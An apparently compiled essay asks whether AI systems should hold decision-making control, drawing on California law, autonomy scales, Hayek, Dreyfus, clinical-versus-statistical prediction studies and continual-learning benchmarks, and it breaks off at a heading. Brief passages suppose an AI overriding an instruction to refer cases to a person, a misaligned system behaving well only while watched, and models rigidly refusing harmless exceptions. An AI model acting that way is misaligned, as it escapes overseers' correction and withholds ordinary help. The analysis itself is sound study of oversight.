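# Can AI systems be trusted with decision-making control? The argument from limited context and lack of judgment

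## The claim and what it assumes

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now write, classify, forecast and plan well enough that employers, hospitals and armed forces use them to inform decisions. People who agree about what these systems can do often disagree about whether they should also have decision-making control, meaning the authority to act on a decision without a person approving it first. Many think current systems may advise but should not be in charge, because they have too little information about the situation and lack the judgment to use what they have well.

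An employer might use an AI system to read timecards, and the system might flag one employee as chronically absent. Under one arrangement, the system sends the personnel department a recommendation to dismiss her, and a member of staff opens her file, finds that she is on legally protected leave, and drops the matter. Under another arrangement, the same software makes the same mistake from the same data, but the system dismisses her itself by closing her account, stopping her pay and sending the letter.

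The timecard case comes from The National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills*, which uses it to explain SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act". From July 1, 2027, a Californian employer that relies primarily on automated output to discipline or dismiss someone must have a person corroborate the decision, according to the same publication's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human* reports that another Californian law, AB 1979, allows hospitals and clinics to take advice from AI but not to let it replace a licensed professional's judgment. ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* quotes the sponsor of SB 947, state senator Jerry McNerney, on the general view: "AI must remain a tool controlled by humans".

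### Degrees of control

Engineers have for decades divided the range between advice and full control into levels. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces this practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank created for remotely operated undersea machines. Four levels are enough here.

| Degree of control | What happens to the system's output | In the timecard case |
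|---|---|---|
| Advice | A person weighs it with other evidence and decides | A manager reads the flag and makes her own inquiry |
| Human sign-off | The system decides, but nothing happens until a person approves | The system drafts the dismissal and a manager must sign it |
| Supervision with a power to stop | The decision takes effect at once, while a person watches and can halt the system | The letter goes out, and a manager reading the log can shut the system off |
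| No review | The decision takes effect and nobody looks at it | The letter goes out, and only a complaint would draw anyone's attention |

A system has decision-making control if its decisions take effect before anyone approves them, even if a supervisor is watching closely and can stop it. Human oversight is a broader term for any arrangement that lets people check, correct or stop a system's decisions, including requiring approval before they take effect.

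Much of the recent work concerns agents, AI models that pursue a goal over many steps using tools such as email, payments or code. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades agents by whether the user acts as an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An agent consults an approver only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential, so it does much of its work without sign-off. Some review remains even at the highest level of autonomy, where the observer can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch but can do nothing else.

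Different scales use the same labels for different things. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares several scales. In one, the "consultant" is an AI that contributes when a person calls on it, but in Feng and colleagues' scale, the consultant is the user, whom an agent in the lead asks for preferences. It is therefore safer to describe a system by who can block what, and when.

Feng and colleagues' scale is useful because it treats an agent's level of autonomy as a design decision, separate from its capability. A developer can make a very capable agent ask before every step, or let a weak one run unattended if the job is narrow enough. Their example of a weak agent is one that can only call a calculator, which it does all day without supervision. Showing that a system is clever or limited therefore doesn't settle how much control it should have.

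### The argument in steps

Spelled out, the case for keeping people in charge runs roughly as follows.

1. Roles that carry decision-making control bring cases that the people who wrote the rules did not foresee.
2. Handling those cases well takes context and judgment.
3. Current AI systems lack enough of both.
4. Human oversight makes up the lack.
5. Therefore people should keep decision-making control.

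The claim about unforeseen cases is probably the easiest to support. In *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025) cite research on business processes that found unplanned exceptions "surprisingly frequent", and they explain these exceptions using the economics of contracts. A complete contract would say what each party owes in every possible state of the world. Nobody can foresee all of those states or afford to negotiate over them, so real contracts have gaps, and someone has to decide what to do when something happens that the contract doesn't cover. Instructions to an AI system have gaps for the same reason. How often this happens and how serious the consequences are vary a great deal from role to role, and the evidence is in records of the work.

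Whether the unusual cases call for judgment, rather than more data or a better rule, is partly a philosophical question and partly an empirical one. Psychologists have long compared people's case-by-case decisions with the output of simple statistical formulas. If the formulas do better even though people can make exceptions, then some of what passes for judgment is noise.

The claim that current systems fall short rests on live trials, crisis simulations, incident records and tests in which agents run simulated businesses. It goes out of date faster than the argument's other claims, because a result on a model from 2024 is evidence about that model, and developers have since replaced many of the models in the published studies.

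The claim about oversight is about people, so the evidence has to come from experiments on overseers and records of systems already in use. The Straits Times column *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI* describes the usual hope that machines will add speed and accuracy while humans supply "expertise, context, judgment and accountability". The columnist doubts that this happens by itself, partly because of automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

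Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion follows only if the bad decisions that oversight prevents outweigh its drawbacks. Oversight takes time and money, and overseers sometimes overturn good decisions. Defenders of the argument seldom state this assumption, perhaps because it seems obvious in the cases they have in mind, such as a dismissal or a missile launch. The premises also give people a reason to keep control only of roles where unforeseen cases are common, while the conclusion covers every role.

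### Two senses of context

"The AI lacks context" can mean two things, with different remedies.

A language model can consider only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Anything outside the window has no effect on the output, even if the system itself wrote it a month earlier. For instance, *AI Boss Fires Employee for Being Late 17 Out of 23 Shifts*, in International Business Times UK, reports that an AI manager at an experimental shop in San Francisco had not consistently enforced its own attendance policy. The AI recommended dismissing a worker, and human staff reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. The limited window is an engineering problem, which developers can address by enlarging the window or having the system save notes and search them.

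Local knowledge consists of facts about a particular place, people or history that people seldom write down. A larger context window does not help with facts that nobody has recorded. *Generative Language Models in Medical Education* gives a clinical example, in which a model may pass examination questions and still fail on local protocols or on a patient's ambiguous account of what is wrong.

The employee's protected leave was recorded in her file, so an employer could prevent this particular mistake by connecting the timecard system to the leave records. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) lists what a human reviewer under SB 947 will need to look at: managers' evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work, peer reviews and witness interviews. Most of these are documents, or could be, and a system with the right permissions could read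 them. The interviews are harder, since what a colleague will say about why someone was late may depend on who asks. So part of the human advantage in context is access, which an employer can grant to software. People can lack local knowledge too, and a reviewer at a distant head office may have less information about the shop floor than a system that has read two years of its messages.

### Judgment as something to test

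Judgment is a vaguer term than context, and an argument that relies on it can become impossible to refute, because a critic can answer any success by saying that the task did not need judgment. Judgment here therefore means deciding what matters in a case, whether the usual rule fits it, and when to stop or ask, all of which can be observed in behaviour. The definition also gives a rough way to tell a failure of judgment from a failure of context, which is to give the system the missing fact and run the case again. If it now decides correctly, it lacked context. If it knows about the protected leave and still recommends dismissal because the policy requires it after that many absences, it lacked judgment.

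DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues tested whether decision-makers can tell when a rule fits. They wrote six scenarios, each with a policy and ten sizes of breach, and gave them to 303 people and to language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. In one scenario, a friend wants flour for a birthday cake and has said to pay no more than $10, but the flour costs $10.01. 92.3% of the people bought it. In another, a shop accepts returns only of shirts in their original condition, and a customer's shirt arrived torn. 72.7% of the people processed the return. The models mostly refused both. People also responded to the size of the breach: 59.6% approved a delivery 0.01 miles outside the permitted radius, while 90.6% refused one 15 miles outside it. The models often refused at nearly the same rate whatever the size of the breach. People refused significantly less often than the models in most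 of the 60 combinations of scenario and breach size, including all 60 for OpenAI's models and 48 for Google's, which were the most flexible.

This is good evidence that the models of 2024 and 2025 were rigid, but weaker evidence that they judged badly, because the standard was what most people chose, and most people may be wrong. In the welfare scenario, 79.1% of participants approved benefits for a family earning one dollar over the income limit. That is kind, but an official who did it routinely would in effect be raising the limit, and software that did it in every office in a country certainly would. The results on consistency are harder to dispute. In the customer-service scenario, the combined refusal rate of Anthropic's models first fell and then rose as the breach grew worse, which is hard to defend on any view of what the shop owes its customers. The scenarios also required a yes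 or a no, even though phoning the friend might be the best answer in the flour scenario, so they show little about whether a model can tell when to ask.

The rigidity can also be reduced. When the researchers further trained OpenAI's models on just 50 examples of people explaining their decisions, the models' choices moved closer to human ones, including in scenarios not included in the training. Asking a model to reason within an ethical framework had very little effect and mostly produced ethical-sounding reasons for refusing.

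### Competence and intentions

The discussion so far concerns competence. People also distrust AI systems because a system might pursue something other than what its owners want. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the values the AI developer wants its Claude models to have, separates the two concerns. It traces most foreseeable unsafe behaviour to harmful values, limited knowledge (of the model itself, the world or the setting), or a lack of the wisdom needed to turn good values and knowledge into good actions. The argument from context and judgment concerns knowledge and wisdom, so it would apply in full even to a system with flawless intentions.

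In practice the line blurs when a system goes beyond its limits. *AAPM WGEPA Report 437* describes something similar in the training of medical physicists. It frames the supervisor's question as "Do I trust this learner to do that clinical task?", and the answer depends on whether the trainee has the skill, admits mistakes and knows when to seek help. Suppose the timecard system cannot see leave records and dismisses the employee anyway. The dismissal letter would read the same under two different explanations. Perhaps nothing in the system's processing registered that leave might explain the absences, which is incompetence. Or perhaps it did register this, had instructions to refer such cases to a person, and went ahead because its training had rewarded finished tasks.

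A long run of correct dismissals is good evidence that a system is competent at dismissals. It is weaker evidence of good intentions, since a system with bad aims could behave well for as long as people were checking. Feng and colleagues raise a related worry that when users only approve actions, a misaligned agent could exploit their inattention to get risky ones through. Anthropic wants people to be able to stop its models for now because the models may have mistaken beliefs, a limited understanding of context, or flawed values. Better judgment would not resolve the concern about values.

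### The reliability counterargument

The opposing view is based on how organisations grant authority, which is over specific decisions rather than in general. A new employee may be allowed to approve refunds up to some amount, and later a larger one. ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?* similarly argues that letting an AI agent suggest a reply to a customer is different from letting it send one, and that an agent that can safely spot a discrepancy in an invoice may be unfit to change the supplier's bank details. On this view, whether AI can be trusted with decisions is too broad a question, just as it would be for people.

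The counterargument is that, on some tasks, an AI system's errors will do less harm than those of the person who would otherwise decide. For a defined task, it is possible to count both sets of errors and weigh them by the harm they do. The comparison should be with the actual manager, who is tired and has forty files, not an ideal one. On this view, the system should decide where its errors do less harm and adding a human reviewer does not reduce that harm further.

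The condition about the reviewer matters because a reviewer can introduce errors as well as correct them. Let *e* be the share of cases the system gets wrong, *d* the share of those errors that a reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of the system's correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly overturns. With review, the error rate becomes *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*. Suppose that, however often the system errs, the reviewer corrects half of its errors and wrongly overturns 1% of its correct decisions. If the system errs in 10% of cases, review lowers the rate to 5.9%. If it errs in 2%, review barely changes the rate, which becomes 1.98%. If it errs in 1%, review raises the rate to about 1.5%. These figures are invented, and the calculation treats all errors as equally serious. In practice, catching the one ruinous mistake in a thousand may be worth many needless reversals. Still, the example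 shows how the same oversight can help with a poor system and do harm with a good one. Feng and colleagues also accept this possibility, giving the example of information so complex that a user who steps in adds errors the agent would have avoided.

A defender of human control will answer that an error rate covers only the cases somebody thought to test, and that the trouble comes from the others. A senior cardiologist in *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* wanted proof that a system worked "in our patients and in our hospital". Someone who bases trust on reliability can accept most of this. People also meet unforeseen cases and get some of them wrong, and an organisation can split the work between people and AI. In ITPro's invoice example, the agent settles small variances within an agreed tolerance and passes unusual cases to a person.

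That division of labour works only if something sorts the unusual cases from the ordinary ones. A fixed threshold can do this for invoice amounts. But the timecards of the employee on leave look exactly like those of someone who has stopped turning up. The system would have to notice that a case that looks routine might not be, and knowing when to stop and ask is part of the judgment in dispute.

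## Theoretical arguments that machines lack judgment, and the replies

Long before language models existed, economists and philosophers gave reasons to keep machines, or distant officials, away from certain decisions. Some of their arguments concern what a decider can know, and others concern what it takes to use that knowledge well. The most quotable argument, a line attributed to an IBM training manual, is about accountability. Some of the arguments would apply to any possible machine, while others apply only to current systems.

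### Local and tacit knowledge

The classic account of local knowledge is Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), which argues against central economic planning. Hayek granted that planners might find good scientific advisers, but he thought they would lack "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as a shipper's knowledge of which steamers are about to sail half empty. Practically everyone has some knowledge of this kind that others lack, and can use it only by making the decision or taking an active part in it. A central office has to rely on statistics, which lump together things that differ in location or quality, and those differences may be the ones that matter. Hayek therefore wanted to leave decisions to people familiar with the circumstances.

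Hayek's argument applies to people and machines alike when they make decisions from a distance. His central board consisted of people, and it lacked local facts. An AI system at head office that dismisses staff in 400 branches based on their timecards has the same problem, though one that reads a single branch's messages may know more about that branch than a distant manager does. The argument does suggest that giving a system access to the records will not be enough, because much local knowledge is out of date before anyone writes it down, and people seldom record a fact until they have some reason to think it matters.

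Hayek also saw that the person on the spot has too little information about conditions elsewhere. He argued that market prices convey enough of this information for people to act sensibly. Inside an organisation, there is often no such signal. A branch manager may not know that another branch needs the skills of the staff she is about to dismiss, but a system that reads every branch's reports might.

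The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that people know more than they can tell. Someone can pick out a familiar face in a crowd without being able to explain how, so even a complete set of records would not contain the explanation. This is a serious problem for a machine that runs on written rules, but less serious for one that learns from examples, because it can be trained on labelled faces without anyone stating the rule.

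In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes a dinner at which a biologist said that her work involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that a model could easily be trained to do it. Patel doesn't dispute this, but each laboratory prepares its slides differently, so someone would have to build one training process for this laboratory's macrophages and another for its next small task, which would cost more than it saved. People are useful because they can learn such tasks without a custom training process. On this view, machines can learn tacit knowledge, but present systems are limited by the cost of teaching it to them separately in each place.

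### Learning on the job

Six months earlier, Patel (2025) had made the general argument in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, claiming that the main difference between language models and employees is that the models don't improve with practice. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do almost any mental work a person can.) He had spent more than a hundred hours trying to get models to do small jobs for his podcast, such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips, and rated the models five out of ten at them. His human editors became very good by noticing small things and thinking about what the audience liked. He compares instructing a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one a page of notes.

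He accepts that a model can learn within a session. After he has rewritten a few of its paragraphs, its suggestions for the next one get better, but it loses that understanding of his taste when the session ends. Having the model summarise the session doesn't fully solve this. He found that the coding agent Claude Code often undid an improvement he had worked out with it earlier, because the summary left out the reason for the change.

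Employers usually give people more authority as they learn the workplace. They have no such reason to give more to a system that knows no more about the workplace on its 300th day than on its first. Patel does not think this obstacle is permanent. He estimated a 50% chance that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as well as a person in any white-collar role.

The engineering reply is that a model can learn a job without any change to its weights, the numbers that developers set during training. A later essay of Patel's, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, sets out this reply before disagreeing with it. If a new employee takes six months to become productive, perhaps developers could fit those six months into the context window. If a job produces 30,000 tokens (word fragments) of text a day, a window of one million tokens would hold about a month of it, and one of 15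 million would hold 500 days. *When Memories Get Good* makes a similar case that context and stored memories can replace changes to the weights for most practical purposes. It adds that updating a model's weights while it is in use tends to cause catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites old knowledge. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that there was evidence the overall problem of getting models to learn on the job might be easier than it looked.

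Patel answers that performance tends to fall as the context gets longer, that storing an ever-growing history for every user would not scale, and that people compress what they learn in a way that helps them generalise. How much this matters presumably depends on how much of the job is text. Six months of experience might fit fairly well in a context window for a claims handler but would not for a saxophonist.

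Two benchmarks from 2026 give some idea of how much current systems learn. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, built six series of tasks, each with hidden regularities that a system could discover as it went along. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with cryptic table names, where prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. Halfway through, the tables get new names and some columns change format. The researchers ran each system twice, once with its history and once starting afresh on every question, and calculated

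gain = (score with history − score without) / (maximum score − score without).

A system that scored 40 out of 100 without its history and 55 with it would have a gain of 25%, or 15 of the 60 points it had missed. The best average gain across the six series was 25.4%, for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in the context window. The same model averaged 18.2% with a notepad that it edited itself. ACE, a dedicated memory system and the most expensive of those tested, averaged 8.6% with GPT-5.4, which averaged 20.1% when it kept its full history.

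So Patel's claim that models don't improve with experience is too strong, at least within one long run of work, and these results give little support to the hope that memory software will close the gap. The comparison includes no people, so it is hard to say whether 25% is bad. Each series is also only tens of tasks long, and the newest models in the comparison date from spring 2026.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) used newer models and longer assignments. Each of its 120 tasks is a sequence of five assignments in one professional role, and the later ones build on the earlier ones. In one task, an engineer maintains a processor design, and the list of bug fixes from the first assignment reappears in the second and the fourth. The best system, Claude Code running Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments and completed all five in 23.3% of the tasks. When systems that failed received feedback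 and one chance to revise, the median improvement was 5.3 percentage points. These figures depend on the difficulty of the work as well as on learning. A system that fails the second assignment automatically fails the remaining three, and passing requires meeting every item on a long checklist, so a system that remembered everything could still do badly because the work was hard.

Learning on the job would also make a measured error rate a weaker basis for trust. In IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, Gabe Goodhart, one of the company's AI architects, points out that fixed weights let people assume that a system that worked yesterday will work today. A model that kept learning might behave differently for different users, and the system making decisions in September would not be quite the same as the one that passed a trial in March. Employees change too, but an employer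 doesn't have thousands of copies of one employee, each changing in a different way.

### Skill, commitment and choice

A system could have all the relevant facts and still handle them badly. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued for decades that we should expect this, because skill does not consist of following rules. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), he and his brother Stuart describe how a novice driver changes gear at the speed the instructor named, while an expert changes gear without thinking about the speed, because long experience has taught her what each situation requires. If they are right, a program built from an expert's rules will perform something like a decent beginner.

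A language model, however, learns from examples rather than written rules, which is roughly how the Dreyfus brothers say people become experts. This part of the argument therefore applies mainly to an older kind of machine. Dreyfus thought that neural networks escaped some of his criticism, but he still doubted that a network without a human body and human needs would generalise from examples as people do. If he was right, the limitation applies to any machine without them. The rigid models in the flour experiment fit his doubt, since they behaved much like the Dreyfus novice although nobody had programmed them with rules. But further training made them more flexible without giving them a body.

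In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher of computing Brian Cantwell Smith draws a different distinction, between judgment and "reckoning", his term for what computers do, including machine learning. Judgment in his sense requires a commitment to the world itself, rather than to one's description of it, and a sense of responsibility for getting it right. In the timecard case, a reckoning system processes a record that marks the employee absent, while someone with judgment treats the record as a claim about a person who might be in hospital, and feels obliged to find out. Smith's criticism applies to existing systems, and he leaves open whether people could someday build a machine that has judgment.

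This commitment, whatever it is, ought to show in conduct. Someone who treats a record as a claim about the world will check it when something looks odd, and will change her mind if it proves wrong. A tester could measure this by giving a system a hundred personnel files, ten of them missing something important, and counting how often the system asks about those ten and how often it asks needlessly about the other ninety. Some evidence already exists, since Asawa and colleagues found that agents often held on to early, mistaken beliefs even after feedback showed that their answers were wrong. This failure to revise a description to fit the world supports Smith's view of the models they tested.

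If two deciders behaved alike in every case, it would be hard to explain why the one with the inner commitment should be chosen. A defender of Smith can answer that no test includes every case, and that a person's commitment is a reason to expect good conduct in untested cases. That makes the philosophical account a prediction about how each kind of decider will handle new cases. The prediction may well be good, but evidence can count against it, and committed people misjudge things too.

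Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that people ought not to give some tasks to computers even if computers could do them. He separated deciding, a kind of calculation that a programmer can in principle automate, from choosing, which draws on values that people acquire by living among other people. His reason covers any machine, since no machine has had a human life. But this is a moral claim about what people owe one another, so evidence of how well machines decide can't settle it. The argument also needs a boundary between the tasks computers may be given and those they may not. Comforting a bereaved parent seems to fall on the human side and approving a $40 refund on the other. Firing an employee is harder to place, because she may want a person to hear her out and may also want whichever process is less likely to fire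 her by mistake.

### Prediction and payoffs

Economists have a narrower, more workable definition of judgment. In *Prediction Machines* (2018), Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb split a decision into a prediction of what is or will be true and a judgment about how much each outcome matters. AI makes predictions cheap, but someone still has to value the outcomes. The table applies this split to the timecard case, with invented payoffs to the employer in thousands of dollars.

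| | The absences have no good reason | The employee is on protected leave |
|---|---|---|
| Dismiss now | +10 | −200 |
| Ask first | +8 | 0 |

If the absences are unjustified, asking first is slightly worse than dismissing the employee immediately because it causes a delay. Let *p* be the probability that she is on leave. Dismissing her now is worth 10(1 − *p*) − 200*p* on average, and asking first is worth 8(1 − *p*), so immediate dismissal is better only when *p* is below 2/202, or about 1%. If the AI system estimates *p* at 5%, dismissing is worth −0.5 and asking is worth 7.6, so the employer should ask.

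Another employer might enter −20 for a wrongful dismissal, perhaps by counting only a likely settlement and ignoring what happens to the employee. The threshold then rises to 2/22, or about 9%. At the same 5%, dismissing is now worth 8.5 and asking is still worth 7.6, so this employer dismisses her. The two employers have the same prediction but enter different values for a wrongful dismissal, and they could not determine that value from timecard data alone.

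Once an employer has filled in the table of payoffs, software can apply it ten thousand times without a person looking at each case, and probably more consistently than a group of managers who each have their own idea of the payoffs. The economists' distinction therefore supports human control over the payoffs, but not a requirement that a person approve each decision. Software can also estimate payoffs from past decisions, although it will then learn the employer's old mistakes along with its values, and it will have few examples of rare outcomes. These limits come from data and design, so they don't apply to every possible machine.

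The scheme works less well when nobody foresaw the outcome. This table has no column for a broken time clock, or for two employees with the same name. Someone has to notice that a column is missing, as in the psychologist Paul Meehl's example of a formula that predicts a man's cinema visits but doesn't account for his broken leg. This has to happen before anyone can assign payoffs, and it is closer to what Dreyfus and Smith meant by judgment.

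### Who answers for the decision

According to a line attributed to IBM, a computer "can never be held accountable", and "therefore a computer must never make a management decision". Its origin is uncertain. *A computer can never be held accountable* (Willison, 2025) collects the available evidence. Willison believes a photograph of the page first appeared online in February 2017, in a tweet by someone who later said that the page came from internal IBM training in 1979. IBM's corporate archivist searched several times and could not find it, which may mean little, since branch offices apparently often produced material that nobody archived. A flood destroyed the original in 2019, so the evidence is one photograph and its owner's word. The date is plausible, but nothing shows that the sentence was ever company policy. IBM's website now carries the line at the head of Bonderud's *AI decision-making*,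 which credits it to an "IBM Training Manual, 1979" without giving a source.

The line is about who can be held accountable for a decision, not who decides well. It would exclude a computer that had never made a mistake, but not an incompetent manager whose employer can dismiss him. It also assumes that whoever makes a decision must be the one held accountable for it, yet organisations often separate the two. An employer that lets software dismiss people has delegated the decision, but it can still be held accountable for the result, as it can for a faulty lift.

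The line is still partly right. A manager who expects to have to explain a dismissal has a reason to read the employee's file first. Software has no career to lose, although its developers can penalise wrongful dismissals in training. Blame can also spread so widely that nobody really bears it. Guy Pearce, a consultant whom Bonderud interviews, says that "shared accountability often leads to no accountability". Bonderud discusses a crash in April 2024 in which a Tesla in self-driving mode killed a motorcyclist. Police arrested the driver, who admitted to looking at his phone, but one could also blame the manufacturer, the regulator or the people who wrote the code.

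The same article fairly represents the current managerial view. It advises businesses to keep people in the loop, by having staff either approve actions beforehand or review the results occasionally, and to decide how much to delegate according to risk and reward. Pearce regards lending as low-stakes because the worst outcome is a default, whereas an AI system that puts hospital patients in the wrong order could kill someone. He also says that AI can't handle ethical dilemmas because it looks for the most efficient path. This is less convincing, because what counts as efficient depends on the payoffs someone has chosen. IBM sells AI software and consulting, so it has a financial interest in the advice it gives.

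A person can be held accountable for an AI system without controlling it. *CIOs are being held accountable for AI they don’t fully control* (2026) reports an IBM survey of 2,000 technology executives, in which two-thirds of chief information and technology officers said they were accountable for AI systems they did not fully control. The person blamed for what such a system did may have had little say in it.

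The accountability argument would still apply if models improved, because it covers any machine for as long as courts and employers have no way of holding machines to account. It supports a rule that some identifiable person answers for a system's decisions and has the means to stop the system. This is a form of human oversight, but it doesn't require the person to approve each decision.

### Control without approving every decision

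The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend a version of this position in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to keep getting more capable but think people can and should keep control of it. They distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings. People have always gained power by using tools, so they compare an AI system with a person who also uses AI. In most real work, they argue, such a person will not fall far behind, because extreme speed seldom matters and much of the remaining error comes from chance that nobody can predict. They accept that chess is an exception, where a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine. As a test, they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading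 people to act against their own interests.

If people with assistance can stay close to AI's abilities in this way, they can supervise it with fairly ordinary methods. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest audits before and during use, monitoring that calls in a person when something looks wrong, circuit breakers that halt a system when it crosses a safety threshold, and actions that people can reverse. They have little confidence in human approval as a general method. They argue that requiring it for every action removes most of the benefit of automation, so either the reviewer approves actions without really checking them or the organisation loses out to a less careful competitor. Most of the methods they prefer would leave a system in control of individual decisions. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that Narayanan has even described a future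 in which chief executives hand most of their big decisions to AI. If the report is accurate, people would keep control mainly by being able to take those decisions back.

The case depends heavily on its forecast of AI capability. If an AI system far outperforms assisted people, an overseer who steps in may do more harm than good, like a chess program's human partner. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critic writing as oliviahelens rejects the idea that people can control AI without technical breakthroughs, and objects that the gradual arrival of AI's effects doesn't show that AI resembles earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, so their argument doesn't directly support handing over decisions in war.

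One of Narayanan and Kapoor's safeguards also conflicts with the remedy for missing context. The principle of least privilege, which they borrow from computer security, gives a system only the access its task requires. An employer who applied it strictly might keep the timecard system out of the personnel files, which record the employee's leave. With access to the files, the system is less likely to dismiss her wrongly, but it can do more damage if it malfunctions or an outsider takes it over. The employer can ease the conflict by making a dismissal reversible, for instance by holding the letter for a week. A hospital often can't reverse a decision about whom to treat first.

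## Studies comparing statistical rules with human judgment

Psychologists and sociologists were comparing people's predictions with mechanical rules by the 1920s. The rules were crude, and a clerk could apply most of them by hand, but they did at least as well as trained professionals in nearly every comparison. These studies are therefore the oldest evidence against reserving decisions for people.

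### Formulas against experts

Meehl, the psychologist behind the broken-leg example, reviewed the early studies in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). The book compares clinical prediction, in which a person looks over the evidence and forms an opinion, with statistical prediction, in which a formula or table combines the evidence in a fixed way. Pollock, in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, quotes Meehl's count of 16 to 20 studies, depending on how strictly one judges relevance. In all but one, the statistical method was about as accurate as the clinician or more so.

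In 1928 the sociologist Burgess published a study of people on parole from Illinois prisons. He took 21 facts about each person, such as the crime and the length of the sentence, and counted how many favoured success. Two prison psychiatrists' predictions of success were right 85% and 80% of the time, compared with 76% for the count. Their predictions of failure were right 30% and 51% of the time, compared with 69% for the count. The psychiatrists could also call a case doubtful and make no prediction, while the count had to cover everyone.

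A study by Sarbin bears on the idea that people decide better because they have more context. He compared forecasts of the first-term grades of 162 new students at the University of Minnesota. A clerk put two numbers, an aptitude score and the student's rank at school, into an equation. The university's counsellors had both numbers, an eight-page form, several more test results and an interview with the student. Despite this extra information, the counsellors' forecasts were no more accurate than the equation's. For women, the counsellors' forecasts had a correlation of 0.69 with actual grades, and the equation's had one of 0.70 (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship). For men, the figures were 0.35 and 0.45. Meehl reported no significant difference in 1954. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic)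 Prediction Procedures*, call the difference for men significant, but with only 73 men the earlier reading looks safer.

Meehl was fairly cautious about these results. Nearly all the studies predicted one of three things (success in training, reoffending or recovery from serious mental illness), and some said little about the clinicians. Later research removed much of the doubt. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a 2000 meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues, pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, it was substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, while the experts were substantially better in 6% to 16%.

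Grove and Meehl's summary of the same project describes one way they scored the studies. For each, they took the median difference in accuracy between formula and expert, converted to a common scale on which zero meant a tie. They treated a difference of 0.1 as decisive, which is roughly the gap between hit rates of 50% and 60%, or correlations of 0.50 and 0.57. By that standard, 64 studies favoured the formula, 64 were about level and 8 favoured the expert. They had hoped to find areas where experts do better, but the eight studies had nothing obvious in common.

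Ties were as common as wins for the formula. Grove and Meehl think a tie should count for the formula because it is usually cheaper. Meehl once estimated that a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a clerk apply a formula. The ties could also support keeping an accountable person in charge, since they suggest that doing so often sacrifices little accuracy. But the experts had an advantage in these comparisons. In most studies they had all the formula's data and more, and the formula never had more information than they did.

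### Why adding up works

Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, found that a formula can outperform human judgment even without optimal weights. Regression, the usual statistical method, chooses the weights that best fit past outcomes. Dawes also tried weighting every variable equally. He put each one on a common scale, *z* = (value − average) / standard deviation, and added the results.

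For graduate students in psychology at the University of Oregon, the sum of an admissions test score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's previous college had a correlation of 0.48 with the ratings that faculty members later gave the students. The admissions committee's ratings had a correlation of 0.19, although that figure covers only 23 of the 111 students. The table gives average correlations with the outcome from this comparison and three others that Dawes reports.

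| Prediction | People | Formula imitating each person | Equal weights | Regression, checked on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis, from a personality test | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades, predicted by other Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, predicted by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

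Researchers also fitted formulas to imitate each person's judgments, without using the real outcomes, and these formulas still predicted the outcomes better than the people they imitated. One explanation is that the formula applies a person's general policy consistently from case to case. But formulas with random weights, where only the sign of each weight was fixed in advance, did about as well as the imitations. The exact weights matter little because different weightings produce similar rankings. For example, if *X* and *Y* are uncorrelated and equally variable, the scores *X* + 2*Y* and 2*X* + *Y* have a correlation of 0.80.

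Dawes concludes that people are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining the information. In a study by Einhorn, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. They recorded specific features and then rated the overall severity. Their severity ratings had almost no relationship to how long the patients lived. A regression that combined the recorded features did predict survival, but it depended on doctors who could recognise those features under a microscope.

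### The broken leg

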